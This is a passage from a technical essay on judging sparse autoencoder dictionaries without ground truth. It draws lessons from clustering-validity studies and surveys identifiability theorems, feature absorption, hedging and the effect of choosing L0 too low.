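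*Towards a Standard Methodology to Evaluate Internal Cluster Validity Indices* (Gurrutxaga, Muguerza and colleagues, 2011) pointed out a weakness in this design. The tests counted an index as successful if it picked the clustering with the true number of groups, but the algorithm may have produced a bad clustering with that number. In one of the paper's examples, four compact groups lie among scattered noise points. When single-linkage is set to return four groups, it merges three of the real ones and turns two noise points into separate groups. When it is set to return ten, it separates all four real groups correctly. An index that prefers the ten-group clustering has chosen the better one, but the usual test counts that choice as an error.

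Milligan and Cooper checked whether the clustering with the true number of groups was also the best one, and it was in about 95% of their cases. Their clean data contributed a lot to that rate. Gurrutxaga and colleagues ran k-means ten times on each of ten data sets, and in 68 of the 100 runs the clustering closest to the truth had the wrong number of groups. They proposed counting an index as successful if it picks the clustering closest to the true one, as measured by an external index. This raised the average success rate of the seven indices they tested from 25.0% to 46.3% and changed their ranking. Calinski–Harabasz led under the old rule with 39 successes in 100 runs, but its 58 successes under the new rule put it behind the C-index with 66 and Gamma with 65.

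The new rule requires choosing an external index, and external indices disagree too. Gurrutxaga and colleagues used different external indices to measure how close the same clusterings of one data set, four nested arcs, were to the true groups. With variation of information, an index based on entropy, Calinski–Harabasz succeeded in eight of ten runs and the C-index in none. With the plain Rand index, Calinski–Harabasz succeeded in none and the C-index in six.

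### How far the winners depend on the data

Arbelaitz and colleagues used the corrected rule on a much larger scale. They compared 30 indices on 720 artificial data sets, which varied in the number of groups (two, four or eight), the number of dimensions, overlap, density and noise. Combining the data sets with three clustering algorithms and three external indices gave 6,480 test configurations. The silhouette was the only index to succeed in more than half of them. The Calinski–Harabasz index and a variant of Davies–Bouldin each succeeded in more than 45%. There were at least 13 candidate clusterings for each data set, so guessing would have succeeded less than 8% of the time.

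The average over all 30 indices fell sharply as the data got harder, from 50.2% with two groups to 24.8% with eight. Overlap reduced it from 52.9% to 17.6%, and adding 10% random noise cut it to about a third. The best index also changed with the conditions. Calinski–Harabasz beat the silhouette on noiseless data, and also when k-means had produced the clusterings.

Four of the indices had very different fortunes in the three studies.

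| Index | Milligan and Cooper, 1985 | Gurrutxaga and colleagues, 2011 (7 indices) | Arbelaitz and colleagues, 2013 (30 indices) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calinski–Harabasz | first | joint third | third |
| C-index | top five | first | bottom group |
| Gamma | top five | second | bottom group |
| Dunn | not tested | joint third | bottom group |

Overlap between groups probably explains the results for the C-index and Gamma. Arbelaitz and colleagues observed that neither seems to work at all when groups overlap. The groups in the 1985 data did not overlap, and those in all the 2011 artificial data were well separated. Readers of the 1985 results could not have foreseen this weakness, although Milligan and Cooper warned that some of their results might depend on the data.

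The silhouette's top ranking has a similar limitation. Every planted group in the 2013 study was a round cloud of normally distributed points, the shape the silhouette favors, so the two rows of six could not have occurred there. On 20 real data sets, with class labels as the truth, the silhouette and Calinski–Harabasz both fell in the ranking, and an index called the score function came first. Another simulation, *Determination of the Number of Clusters in a Data Set*, put a different rule ahead, the cubic clustering criterion, and found that a rule's accuracy depends on the clustering algorithm it is paired with.

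In all these tests, an index is used to choose among at most a few dozen clusterings, each from a reasonable algorithm. Gagolewski, Bartoszuk and Cena tested indices more harshly in *Are Cluster Validity Measures (In)valid?* (2021) by searching for the clusterings that maximise them. For many well-known indices, these clusterings matched expert knowledge poorly. An index that works tolerably for comparing k-means results can therefore still be a bad objective to optimise.

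### Class labels as a substitute for the truth

Real data rarely come with known clusters, so researchers commonly use data sets made for classification and treat the class labels as the true groups. Färber, Günnemann and colleagues accepted the reason for wanting an external standard, which is that internal indices tend to restate the objective of some particular clustering method, so a method designed for that objective will score best. But in *On Using Class-Labels in Evaluation of Clusterings* (2010), they argued that class labels are a poor substitute for known clusters. A class may consist of several natural groups, or several classes may form one. An algorithm that correctly sets outliers aside also scores lower, because every outlier has a class label.

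Färber and colleagues' more basic objection was that people cluster data to find groupings they do not already know, so a result that differs from the labels may be what they wanted. The same objects can also be grouped in several valid ways. Genes, for example, have multiple functional relationships, and a clustering may pick up any of them. The researchers wanted data sets that record all the known valid groupings of each object, with new ones added as people discover them.

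Zhang, Zhong and Yuan (2019), in *A Critical Note on the Evaluation of Clustering Algorithms*, built a small example in which the class labels conflict with the clusters in the data. They drew points from three separate clouds and gave two of the clouds the same class label. k-means with three groups found the three clouds.

| | Silhouette | Adjusted Rand index against the labels |
|---|---|---|
| k-means, three groups | 0.746 | 0.499 |
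| k-means, two groups | 0.608 | 1.000 |

The internal index scores the three clouds better, and the external index scores the two classes better. Zhang and colleagues call the three-group answer the reasonable one, and it clearly looks that way on a plot. But their judgement depends on seeing the data in two dimensions and on treating a cluster as a dense region. Someone who wanted to recover the two classes would disagree.

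They also took 400 records of height and weight for men and women. The points form a single cloud. Putting them all in one group scores 0 against the labels, and splitting them in two with k-means scores 0.569. The split is an improvement if the true clusters are the two populations, but not if they are dense regions.

### Do true clusters exist?

von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon (2012), in *Clustering: Science or Art?*, think the search for a general standard is a mistake. On their view nobody can evaluate a clustering without knowing why the user wants it and what the user will do with it. They propose a taxonomy of clustering problems, with a method of evaluation for each kind of use. Arbelaitz and colleagues knew of this argument and ran their context-independent comparison anyway, on the ground that its results would be useful for context-dependent evaluation too. That seems right as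 far as failures go, since an index that cannot find well-separated groups is unlikely to be much help anywhere. It is less convincing as a reason to trust the winner.

Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, argues that which clusters count as "true" depends on the researcher's aim. Some researchers want clusters that correspond to a real distinction, such as biological species, while others want to divide their data for a practical reason, such as compression, and accept arbitrary boundaries. Even when the aim is to find real categories, the data alone cannot determine the right clusters, because the same objects usually fall into real categories in many ways. Hennig therefore asks researchers to state which kind of cluster they want before they choose a method or an index. For example, a species may be spread over a large area and vary a lot in size, so methods that penalise large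 distances within a group, such as k-means, are unsuitable for finding species. By the same reasoning, the silhouette would be unsuitable for judging the result.

Some groupings are still better than others. Hennig holds that classification should be guided by scientific observation and should not lump phenomena together arbitrarily. In *Onset of an outline map to get a hold on the jungle*, Van Mechelen, Hennig and Kiers (2023) likewise start from the premise that a data set has no unique best clustering. They accept that a user may still want to find a meaningful underlying distinction, but say this requires subject knowledge that connects the distinction to the data.

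The model-based view gives "true" a firmer meaning by assuming that each point came from one of several probability distributions, called the components of a mixture. A clustering is then right or wrong about which component produced each point, regardless of anyone's purpose. The planted-cluster experiments all rely on this idea of truth. A fitted mixture model also gives the probability that each point belongs to each component, which is useful in practice.

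The answer depends on which distributions the model allows. Suppose the data come from two equally common normal components with the same standard deviation and centres 1.5 standard deviations apart. The combined data have a single peak, and even an ideal rule assigns 23% of the points to the wrong component. There are two clusters on the model-based view but only one on the dense-region view. A mixture of normal components may also split a single group into several if the group's distribution is flat instead of bell-shaped, because several components may fit it best. Hennig objects that a hidden category of this kind may not be the only real one, and may not show up in the data at all. For example, the distinction between men and women is real, but their answers to an attitude survey may not differ.

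Outside artificial data, where the experimenter chose the distributions, a model-based truth is therefore no more secure than the assumption about their form.

### What carries over to feature dictionaries

The C-index and Gamma are a warning for anyone who validates a dictionary score on synthetic activations. A good result supports the score for data that resemble the synthetic data, but the score can still fail completely when a property that the test held constant, such as overlap, changes. Experimenters can reduce this risk by varying the properties that real activations might have and reporting the results for each separately, as Arbelaitz and colleagues did in their clustering tests. Real data with known groups are only a partial remedy. Van Mechelen, Boulesteix and colleagues (2018), in *Benchmarking in cluster analysis*, note that such data are less representative of real clustering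 problems, in which nobody knows the groups beforehand.

The correction by Gurrutxaga and colleagues also applies to SAEs, because an SAE can have the true number of latents or the true L0 and still have learned the wrong directions. A test should therefore check whether the best-scoring dictionary is the one closest to the true features, not whether it has the right width or sparsity. The test should also use more than one measure of closeness. In the earlier example, the MCC was 0.78 and nearest-feature matching gave 0.88 for the same two latents, and the nested arcs show that changing the measure can reverse a ranking.

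Färber and colleagues' criticism of internal indices also applies to L0 and explained variance, which are close to what SAE training already optimises. Their criticism of labels also applies to scoring a dictionary against human concepts. For example, a dictionary with separate latents for legal French and conversational French would score lower against a single label for French, even if the model does process the two differently.

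Hennig also applied nine clustering methods to 42 real data sets, 30 of which came with a "true" clustering. On those 30, he used regression to relate properties that can be measured without knowing the truth, such as small distances within groups, to how closely a clustering matched the true one. SAE researchers can do the same on synthetic activations, with existing scores as the measured properties and MCC as the target, but the result would hold only for activations like the ones they generated.

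The indices themselves mostly do not transfer. The silhouette requires each point to belong to one group and have a nearest other group, but an activation with 50 active latents belongs to 50 overlapping sets. When activations have thousands of dimensions, researchers also cannot resort to a plot as Zhang and colleagues did.

The debate about true clusters applies only partly to network features, because researchers can also test how the network uses its activations. Nothing further happens to a table of heights and weights after someone groups it, so little except the user's purpose can decide between one group and two. In a network, later layers compute with the activations, so two dictionaries that fit them equally well can lead to different predictions about what changing a latent will do. If the purpose is to learn how the model computes, an experiment can show which predictions are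 wrong.

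## Whether sparsity and reconstruction single out one dictionary

Fixing the width and L0 removes the bias towards large dictionaries, but the true dictionary still may not score higher than the others. Two different dictionaries of the same width may reconstruct every activation equally well with equally many latents, and any score computed only from fit and sparsity is then the same for both. Such a score can pick out the true dictionary only if the problem is identifiable, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions allow just one solution. Solutions that differ only in order or scale count as one, since renumbering the latents, or doubling a direction and halving its values, leaves the dictionary essentially the same.

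Consider a dictionary with the directions a, b and a + b, ignoring their lengths for now. The activation 2a + b has two exact codes:

2·a + 1·b = 1·a + 1·(a + b)

Both use two latents, so neither fit nor L0 favours one over the other.

The ambiguity can extend to whole dictionaries. Suppose that the true features are a and b, at right angles, and that every activation contains both, with more of a than of b. The dictionary {a, b} reconstructs everything with two latents, and so does {a, a + b}. Both have an L0 of 2 and an explained variance of 1, but the MCC is 1 for the true dictionary and 0.85 for the other. (A penalty on the total of the latent values would break the tie, but in favour of the wrong dictionary.)

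The tie depends on the data. If b sometimes occurs alone, {a, a + b} needs two latents instead of one to represent b, and one latent must have a negative value, which most SAEs do not allow. Identifiability theorems formalize this observation as conditions on the directions and on which combinations of features occur.

### When an activation has only one code

Suppose first that the dictionary D is known and that each code uses at most *k* latents. If every set of up to 2*k* directions in D is linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others, then every activation has at most one exact code. If two codes z and z′ give the same activation, then Dz = Dz′, so D(z − z′) = 0. The difference z − z′ involves at most 2*k* latents, and a weighted sum of linearly independent directions is zero only if all the weights are zero, so z = z′.

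The directions a, b and a + b meet this condition for *k* = 1, because no two of them are parallel, but not for *k* = 2, which is why 2a + b has two codes. The condition is also necessary if latent values may have either sign, because whenever 2*k* directions have a weighted sum of zero, moving half of the terms to the other side of the equation gives two codes for one activation.

The condition can hold under superposition. Hillar and Sommer (2011) note in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* that randomly generated dictionaries satisfy it with very high probability, even when they have many more directions than dimensions.

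### When the activations determine the dictionary

In practice the dictionary is unknown too. Hillar and Sommer proved that the same condition is still enough, given sufficiently many and varied activations. If a dictionary has *m* directions, the same number as the true one, and reconstructs all the activations exactly with at most *k* latents each, then it is the true dictionary up to order and scale. The theorem assumes the independence condition only for the true dictionary.

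The argument is easy when each activation contains a single feature. Each activation then lies along one true direction, and a single latent in the rival dictionary can reconstruct it only if that latent's direction lies along the same line. No two true directions are parallel, so the rival dictionary must contain a separate direction for each, and it has only *m* directions in total.

With two features per activation, the activations that contain a and b fill out a plane. If there are enough of them, several must share the same two latents in the rival dictionary, so these latents span the same plane. Activations that contain a and some third feature c determine another plane in the same way. The two planes meet only in the line along a, so the rival must have a direction along that line. If a never occurs without b, no second plane contains that line, and the argument no longer shows that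 the rival has a direction there. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that, without further assumptions, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate two features that always occur together.

By Hillar and Sommer's theorem, *k* + 1 activations for every possible combination of *k* features are enough if the codes are drawn at random. With 4,096 features and *k* = 40, that is about 10⁹⁸ activations, though far fewer may be enough. Two other results require much less data but make stronger assumptions. In the table, *n* is the dimension of the activations.

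| | True dictionary | Codes | Activations needed | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillar and Sommer | known width; every 2*k* directions independent | every combination of *k* features occurs | *k* + 1 per combination | any exact *k*-sparse dictionary of that width is the true one |
| Spielman and colleagues | exactly *n* directions | random and sparse | on the order of *n* log *n* | the codes are unique, and a fast algorithm finds them if they are sparse enough |
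| Gribonval and Schnass | exactly *n* directions, with little overlap | random; each value is zero or normally distributed | on the order of *n* log *n* | the true dictionary is a local minimum of the total absolute latent value |

The results in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) and *Dictionary Identification* (Gribonval and Schnass, 2009) apply to dictionaries with as many directions as dimensions, which excludes superposition. Showing that the true dictionary is a local minimum is also a weak guarantee, because it means only that no small change to that dictionary improves the objective, and a very different dictionary might still do better.

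These theorems also do not directly apply to ranking dictionaries, because they describe perfect reconstructions or optima of an objective, while researchers compare SAEs that all reconstruct imperfectly. Even if only the true dictionary fits perfectly, the better-fitting of two imperfect dictionaries may not be closer to the true one.

### Theorems about sparse autoencoders

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* calls an SAE design nearly identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data are guaranteed to give nearly the same directions and latent values, up to order and sign. This definition does not mention true features. The paper's impossibility theorem shows that the latent values can differ even when the dictionary is fixed. For any *k* from 2 up to the dimension (and at least two below the width), there is a dictionary for which, if one continuous encoder reconstructs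 all activations to within some error using at most *k* latents, another continuous encoder does so with the same error bound. The two encoders activate different latents on some input if the reconstructions ever have a component in a particular plane.

The proof constructs such a dictionary. For *k* = 2, it could contain the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1)/√5 and (1, 2)/√5. The activation (3, 3) is the sum of 3 times each of the first two directions, and also the sum of √5 times each of the last two. Any other point in the plane can also be written using either pair, if the coefficients may be negative. An encoder can therefore use either pair for every activation in the plane.

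This dictionary is a special case because all its directions lie in a space of only *k* dimensions. The theorem shows that two training runs could learn exactly the same directions and still differ in which latents fire. It does not show that trained SAEs have this defect, so the paper's abstract overstates the theory by presenting it as proof that SAEs are "highly unstable".

The remedy is a measurable version of the independence condition. Take the latents that fire on either of two activations, and let D_S contain their directions. The approximate restricted isometry property (aRIP) holds at level δ if, for all values z on these latents,

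(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖D_S z‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖².

When δ is below 1, a weighted sum of these directions can be zero only if every weight is zero. The requirement covers only combinations that occur in the data, since checking every combination would be infeasible. Under this requirement, the paper proves that if two SAEs both reconstruct almost every activation with an error of at most ε, they have nearly the same directions and latent values. The differences shrink to zero as ε does.

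The theorem also assumes variety in the codes. For every latent, two independently drawn activations must sometimes share only that latent, which is the crossing of planes again. The values on each set of active latents must also fill a region with positive volume. This last assumption was originally too weak. The authors discovered the error after the paper was accepted, when they formalised the proof in the proof checker Lean, and they fixed it with a stronger assumption.

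Three changes to the SAE follow from the theory: latents may take negative values, training penalises violations of aRIP, and the encoder computes its code in several steps. With all three changes, SAEs trained on synthetic data learned almost identical dictionaries across runs. On activations from the language model Pythia-160M, this design had the lowest reconstruction error of those tested, but its dictionaries agreed slightly less across runs than those of an ordinary TopK SAE. The paper does not claim that an SAE satisfying aRIP has recovered the features that generated the data.

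Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, address the recovery of true features. They assume that each activation is a sum of a few of *n* features with non-negative weights, that a feature has a substantial average weight when it is present, and that different features have nearly perpendicular directions. They also assume that features rarely co-occur, so that when one is present, the chance that any particular other feature is present is far below 1/√*n*, which is 1% for 10,000 features. They prove that, as *n* grows, any other decomposition that meets these conditions must either match the true features ever more closely or split them into finer parts. The theorem does not rule out decompositions that break the conditions, and it gives no basis for choosing between a feature and its split version other than a preference for the smaller dictionary.

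Chen and colleagues also proved that a training method that fixes a negative offset for every latent, so that each fires rarely, can find the true features. Every feature ends up with at least one latent pointing almost exactly along it, provided that the feature directions are random, the SAE is wide enough, the offset is suitable, and the features are comparable in frequency and strength. They describe this as the first such guarantee for an SAE training algorithm. To make the proof tractable, they assumed that latents train independently. With three equally strong features per activation and latents that fire on 1% of inputs, their formula requires about a million latents per feature, while their simulations, in which latents interact, needed no more than about three.

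The co-occurrence condition is more likely to matter in practice. In simulations with 256 features, where 1/√*n* is about 6%, the share of recovered features fell sharply as co-occurrence approached that level. Real concepts often co-occur more than this. For example, every text about labradors is also about dogs, so the co-occurrence of those two features is 100%.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined features that overlap more heavily in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*. In one example, three features have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and true values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The last two partly cancel, so the activation is (0.5, 0.2). An SAE with exactly the right directions gives the values 0.5, 0.2 and 0.

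Its reconstruction error is zero, and its MCC would be 1, but it misses one feature and ranks the strongest feature below a weaker one. No encoder could do better from this activation alone, because the feature values (0.5, 1.0, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.2, 0) produce the same activation. The two opposite directions are linearly dependent, so the independence condition fails.

Cui and colleagues studied true directions arranged in opposite pairs or regular polygons, as in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. They proved that an SAE with the true directions minimises the reconstruction error, even though its latent values can be wrong. Recovery becomes full as the probability that a feature is absent approaches 1, and the solution is unique if the SAE also has exactly as many latents as there are features. Their SAE has no offsets and uses the same weights for encoding and decoding, so the failures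 may not carry over in detail to other designs. The positive result is also narrow, because in that limit an active input almost always contains just one feature, and the SAE rarely has to separate features that occur together.

### Hierarchies

The labrador example is a problem for training objectives as well as for proofs. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must meet under the basic loss, which penalizes the sum of the latent values, when those values are non-negative. For a pair of latents such as *dog* and *labrador*, the condition applies after the *labrador* values are shifted and rescaled to have mean 0 and minimum −1. Minus the cosine between the two latents' directions must then lie within the range of the rescaled *labrador* values while *dog* is off.

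If two sparse features are independent, this range usually includes everything from −1 to 1, and any angle is acceptable. But *labrador* is never on while *dog* is off, so the range contains only −1 and the cosine must be 1, which means the two latents would need identical directions. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain separate *dog* and *labrador* latents that fire on the correct inputs, though it can contain mutually exclusive latents, such as one for labradors and one for other dogs.

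An SAE's lack of a general *dog* latent is therefore not evidence that the model lacks a general *dog* feature. The paper tested the pairwise condition on an SAE for the language model GPT-2 small. It found no violations among 3,700 latents on English web text similar to the training data, but it found some on French, German and code. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a dictionary that meets them is consistent with the training objective but may still be wrong about the model.

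A hard limit on the number of active latents has a different effect. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, consider a parent direction p with value u and a child direction c with value v, where the child never occurs without the parent. (Kleinberg is also the author of the clustering theorem.) For any λ ≥ 0,

u·p + v·c = (u + λv)·p + v·(c − λp).

The latents on the right fire on the same inputs as those on the left, but the child's direction has changed. If p and c are perpendicular and λ = 1, the new direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with c. Both dictionaries have the same fit and L0. Peng and colleagues prove that, under further conditions, the firing patterns of common families of parent and child features can be recovered, though not their directions. An MCC would be lower for such a dictionary, even though the correct direction can't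 be determined from the data.

The proof assumes that the child's value can exceed the parent's. Without that assumption, λ could be negative. For instance, if both values are always 1, setting λ = −1 switches the parent off whenever the child is on, which makes the dictionary sparser but loses its general latent.

### Is any dictionary size canonical?

Hillar and Sommer's theorem assumes that the rival dictionary has the true width, which nobody knows for a language model. Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether some width might yield a complete list of indivisible features. They inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some could replace similar latents already there, but others improved the smaller SAE's performance, so it had been missing information. They then trained another SAE on the directions of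 an existing SAE and found that the existing SAE's latents often decomposed into combinations of latents from a smaller one. They concluded that small SAEs are incomplete, that the latents of large SAEs are not atomic, and that researchers might choose the size that suits their task.

The evidence for incompleteness is more direct than the evidence against atomicity, because a direction can be a sum of other directions and still be a true feature. If a model's true features are a, b and a + b, the third decomposes perfectly into the first two. A model might arrange related features this way, and the geometry of the directions alone does not show whether a + b functions as a unit in the model.

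Peng and colleagues argue that one dictionary size is privileged. They assume that the true dictionary has M directions and uses up to K of them at a time, that every combination of K features occurs with sufficiently varied strengths, and that the directions satisfy a quantitative version of the independence condition. They prove that no exact dictionary satisfying the same condition can use fewer than K latents per activation, and that any exact dictionary narrower than M must sometimes use at least 2K. M is therefore the smallest width that permits exact reconstruction with fewer than 2K latents per activation.

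A second theorem covers dictionaries that are too narrow and fit only approximately. If the loss is within a constant factor of the best possible for that width, the dictionary recovers every feature that is common enough compared with the total frequency of the features it has no room for. This comes closer to justifying a ranking, because it connects a low but non-zero error to recovery. However, the theorem requires the right K, excludes features that always co-occur, and does not imply that reducing the error further recovers more features.

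The theory predicts that wider SAEs keep many of the features found by narrower ones. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match, defined as a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072. Matches this close are very unlikely to occur by chance in thousands of dimensions, but the threshold is too low to rule out compounds such as the whole-object latents in the coloured-shapes example, which had a similarity of 0.71 with each of their colour and shape. The result is therefore evidence against the view that every latent keeps splitting, but it does not show that the persistent directions are atomic.

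In some cases a general feature, such as "begins with *a*", faded at intermediate widths and returned at larger ones. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller SAEs more active latents. Some of the splitting that researchers attribute to width may therefore come from setting L0 too low.

### The same problem in disentanglement research

Machine-learning researchers who study disentangled representations try to learn a description of data in which each coordinate captures one underlying factor, such as an object's colour or size. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this is impossible without further assumptions. If the data depend on two or more independent factors whose joint distribution has a density, there are infinitely many other sets of factors that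 have the same joint distribution and produce the same distribution of data, but in which every factor is a mixture of all the original ones.

In the simplest case, two factors z₁ and z₂ are independent standard normal variables, and so are their mixtures (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2. For other distributions, one can build such mixtures by stretching each factor until it is normal, rotating, and undoing the stretching. Any method that uses only the data cannot distinguish the original factors from the mixtures, however much data there is, and a representation that separates one set must mix the other.

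Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven data sets with known factors. The methods generally achieved the properties their objectives rewarded, but the researchers found no reliable way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels, which is the same problem as ranking dictionaries without ground truth.

The theorem does not apply directly to SAEs, because a feature that is exactly zero on most inputs has no density, and because an SAE's decoder must be linear, which rules out most of the alternative factors. Sparsity also favours the unrotated factors, since an input that contains only z₁ has one active factor before the 45-degree rotation and two after it. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) similarly points out that the theorem ignores structure that real data may have and that may favour the right solution.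 For SAEs, the assumed structure is a sparse linear sum, which can make the features identifiable, but only if the activations have that structure.

### Which assumptions can be checked on real activations

Reconstruction error is the easiest condition to check, and it is not close to the zero that the exact theorems require. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* reports a lowest error of 0.148 for Pythia-160M, on activations scaled to length 1. The remaining error may come from noise, missing features or structure that is not a sparse sum. A lower error would not be conclusive either, because widening the dictionary can also reduce it.

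Linear independence is harder to check. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* tests it on the sets of latents that fire, using a measure that is 0 when the directions in a set are perpendicular. But this measure is an average over the set, while the theorem requires a bound on the worst case, so a set can score low even if its directions are linearly dependent. For example, if a set of 80 latents contains the directions a, b and (a + b)/√2, and the directions are otherwise perpendicular, the measure is 0.025. That is well below the 0.114 of the best SAE on Pythia-160M, although codes that use those three latents are not unique.

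Researchers can also count how often latents fire together, but the theorems are about how often the model's features do. If two features always co-occur, an SAE may learn a single latent for both, and the counts will not reveal the co-occurrence. Likewise, a learned dictionary can satisfy independence even if the true directions do not. Such checks can show that a dictionary violates a theorem's assumptions, but passing them does not establish that the model's features satisfy those assumptions.

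The true width and the true number of active features remain unknown, although stability across widths offers some indirect evidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* says that feature directions in large language models probably overlap substantially because the features are correlated, and it advises researchers to present SAE latents as one valid approximate decomposition instead of the true features. So a ranking by fit and sparsity shows which dictionary describes the activations more economically, but treating it as a ranking by closeness to the true features requires assumptions that nobody has yet verified for a language model.

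## Sparsity and reconstruction as measures of quality

Researchers have to choose an L0 without knowing the right one. If they choose the wrong L0, the true dictionary can reconstruct the data worse than a wrong dictionary of the same width and L0, rather than just tying with it.

### How the true dictionary can lose

Let f₁ and f₂ be true features with perpendicular directions of length 1, each with a value of 1 when active. Suppose an SAE can use only one latent per activation, with ideal encoding and no offset. The table compares the true dictionary with an alternative in which the compound direction (f₁ + f₂)/√2 replaces f₂.

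| Activation | Probability | Squared error of {f₁, f₂} | Squared error of {f₁, (f₁ + f₂)/√2} |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| f₁ + f₂ | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| f₂ | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected error | | 0.3 | 0.05 |

The true dictionary has to drop one feature whenever both are present. The rival represents that common case exactly and does badly only on the rarer activations that contain f₂ alone. Both dictionaries have two latents and an L0 of 0.7, but the true dictionary explains 0.38 of the variance and the rival explains 0.90. The true dictionary has an MCC of 1, and the rival has an MCC of 0.85. An optimizer would tilt the compound direction about 5 degrees towards f₂, which lowers the error to 0.046.

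If the SAE may use two latents, and their values cannot be negative, the true dictionary reconstructs everything, but its L0 rises to 1.0. The rival's L0 stays at 0.7, and its error stays at 0.05 because writing f₂ in terms of f₁ and the compound direction requires a negative amount of f₁. The true dictionary is therefore better on reconstruction and the rival on sparsity. If latents could take negative values, the rival would also reconstruct everything, with an L0 of 0.8, so it would match the true dictionary on error and still be sparser.

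### What happens when L0 is too low

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed that training does find such mixtures. Their smallest toy model had five perpendicular features, each active on 40% of inputs, so two were active on average. One feature was correlated with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions. They then started an SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four features each picked up part of the first feature's direction. When the correlation was negative, they picked up a negative amount of it, and when there was no correlation, the latents did not mix features.

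Their larger model had 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and 11 features active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the true features. At an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures but many were still correct. At an L0 of 5, every latent was affected, yet the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true features. Some of that gap may come from the trained SAE's offset, since the researchers set the other SAE's offsets to zero. At every L0 below 11, a researcher relying on a plot of reconstruction against sparsity would have rejected the true dictionary.

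Correcting a wrong L0 during training worked only when it started too high. An SAE whose L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 learned the correct features, but one whose L0 was raised from 2 to 11 kept many wrong ones.

The paper also proves that the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error if some inputs have more active features than the SAE is allowed to use. Suppose features i and j are both present, with values mᵢ and mⱼ, and the SAE can activate only latent i. Tilting latent i by a small amount ε towards feature j reduces the error on that input by about 2εmᵢmⱼ. On other inputs the tilt adds an error proportional to ε², which is much smaller when ε is small, so a slight mixture always has lower error than the true direction.

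This argument does not fully explain the experiments. Both values are positive whenever the two features occur together, so the theorem predicts a positive mixture even for features that are uncorrelated or negatively correlated. In the experiments, there was no mixture for uncorrelated features and a negative one for negatively correlated features. The difference is probably because the theorem assumes an SAE without offsets. An offset can supply the average amount of a dropped feature, which leaves only the correlated part for the latents to represent.

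### Detecting a wrong L0 from the dictionary

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose scoring a dictionary without labels by the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of latent directions. If many latents contain a piece of the same feature, their directions overlap and the score rises. In the two-feature example, the score is 0 for the true dictionary and 0.71 for the rival. In the 50-feature model, it was lowest at the true L0, and this remained roughly true when the researchers represented the features in only 40 dimensions.

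*Sparse but Wrong* then tests the score on BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on the language models Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. The score rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Sparse probing, which measures how well a few latents predict a labelled concept, peaked at about the same L0. On layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b, the score was nearly flat over a wide range of higher L0s, so the paper recommends it more for ruling out an L0 that is too low than for finding the best one. Most public SAEs have an L0 below 100, which suggests that many of them have latents that mix features.

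The researchers also projected activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b onto the latent directions. A direction that mixes many features should have large positive and negative projections on arbitrary text. The projections spread widely at L0s of 10 and 2,000, but much less at 200. At 750, most were even closer to zero, but a separate group of large positive projections appeared. They suspect that 750 is too high for some latents and too low for others.

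The match with probing is encouraging, but both scores are proxies. The cosine score is also a weak general measure of quality, because random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a dictionary that had learned nothing would score well. The score is better suited to comparing values of L0 for one SAE design than to comparing designs. Even then, it assumes that the true features overlap little, which may be false for related concepts.

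### Absorption and hedging

Feature absorption occurs when a specific latent takes over part of a general one. Suppose f₁ means *dog* and f₂ means *labrador*, so that f₂ never occurs alone. The rival dictionary in the example, whose *labrador* latent already contains the *dog* direction, then reconstructs every activation exactly and uses one latent instead of two for labradors. The latent that seems to mean *dog* does not activate on labradors, so someone who uses it to find text about dogs will miss text about labradors. Absorption improves L0 and leaves reconstruction unchanged, so neither standard measure counts against it.

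Feature hedging occurs when an SAE has too few latents and one latent mixes several correlated features. Suppose the SAE in the example has only one latent. If the latent points along f₁, the expected error is 0.4. The direction with the lowest expected error, 0.18, lies 36 degrees from f₁, towards f₂. A latent pointing in that direction responds to both features and represents neither correctly.

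*Sparse but Wrong* treats the mixing caused by a low L0 as a version of hedging in which the SAE has too few active latents, rather than too few latents in total. Both shortages can occur together. When the researchers trained SAEs with 25 latents on the 50-feature model, the cleanest ones had an L0 near 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most common. Even those SAEs mixed in some of the features they had no latent for. The correct L0 therefore depends on the SAE's width, and an SAE that is too narrow still mixes features at the correct L0.

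Sparsity can also favor the wrong directions when there are enough latents. Sarawatula and Klindt (2026), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, generated two-dimensional data from two sparse sources and tried every pair of directions on a fine grid. The pairs with the smallest total latent values were closest to the true directions only after whitening, which removes correlations between the coordinates and gives every direction the same variance.

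### Good reconstruction with almost no recovered features

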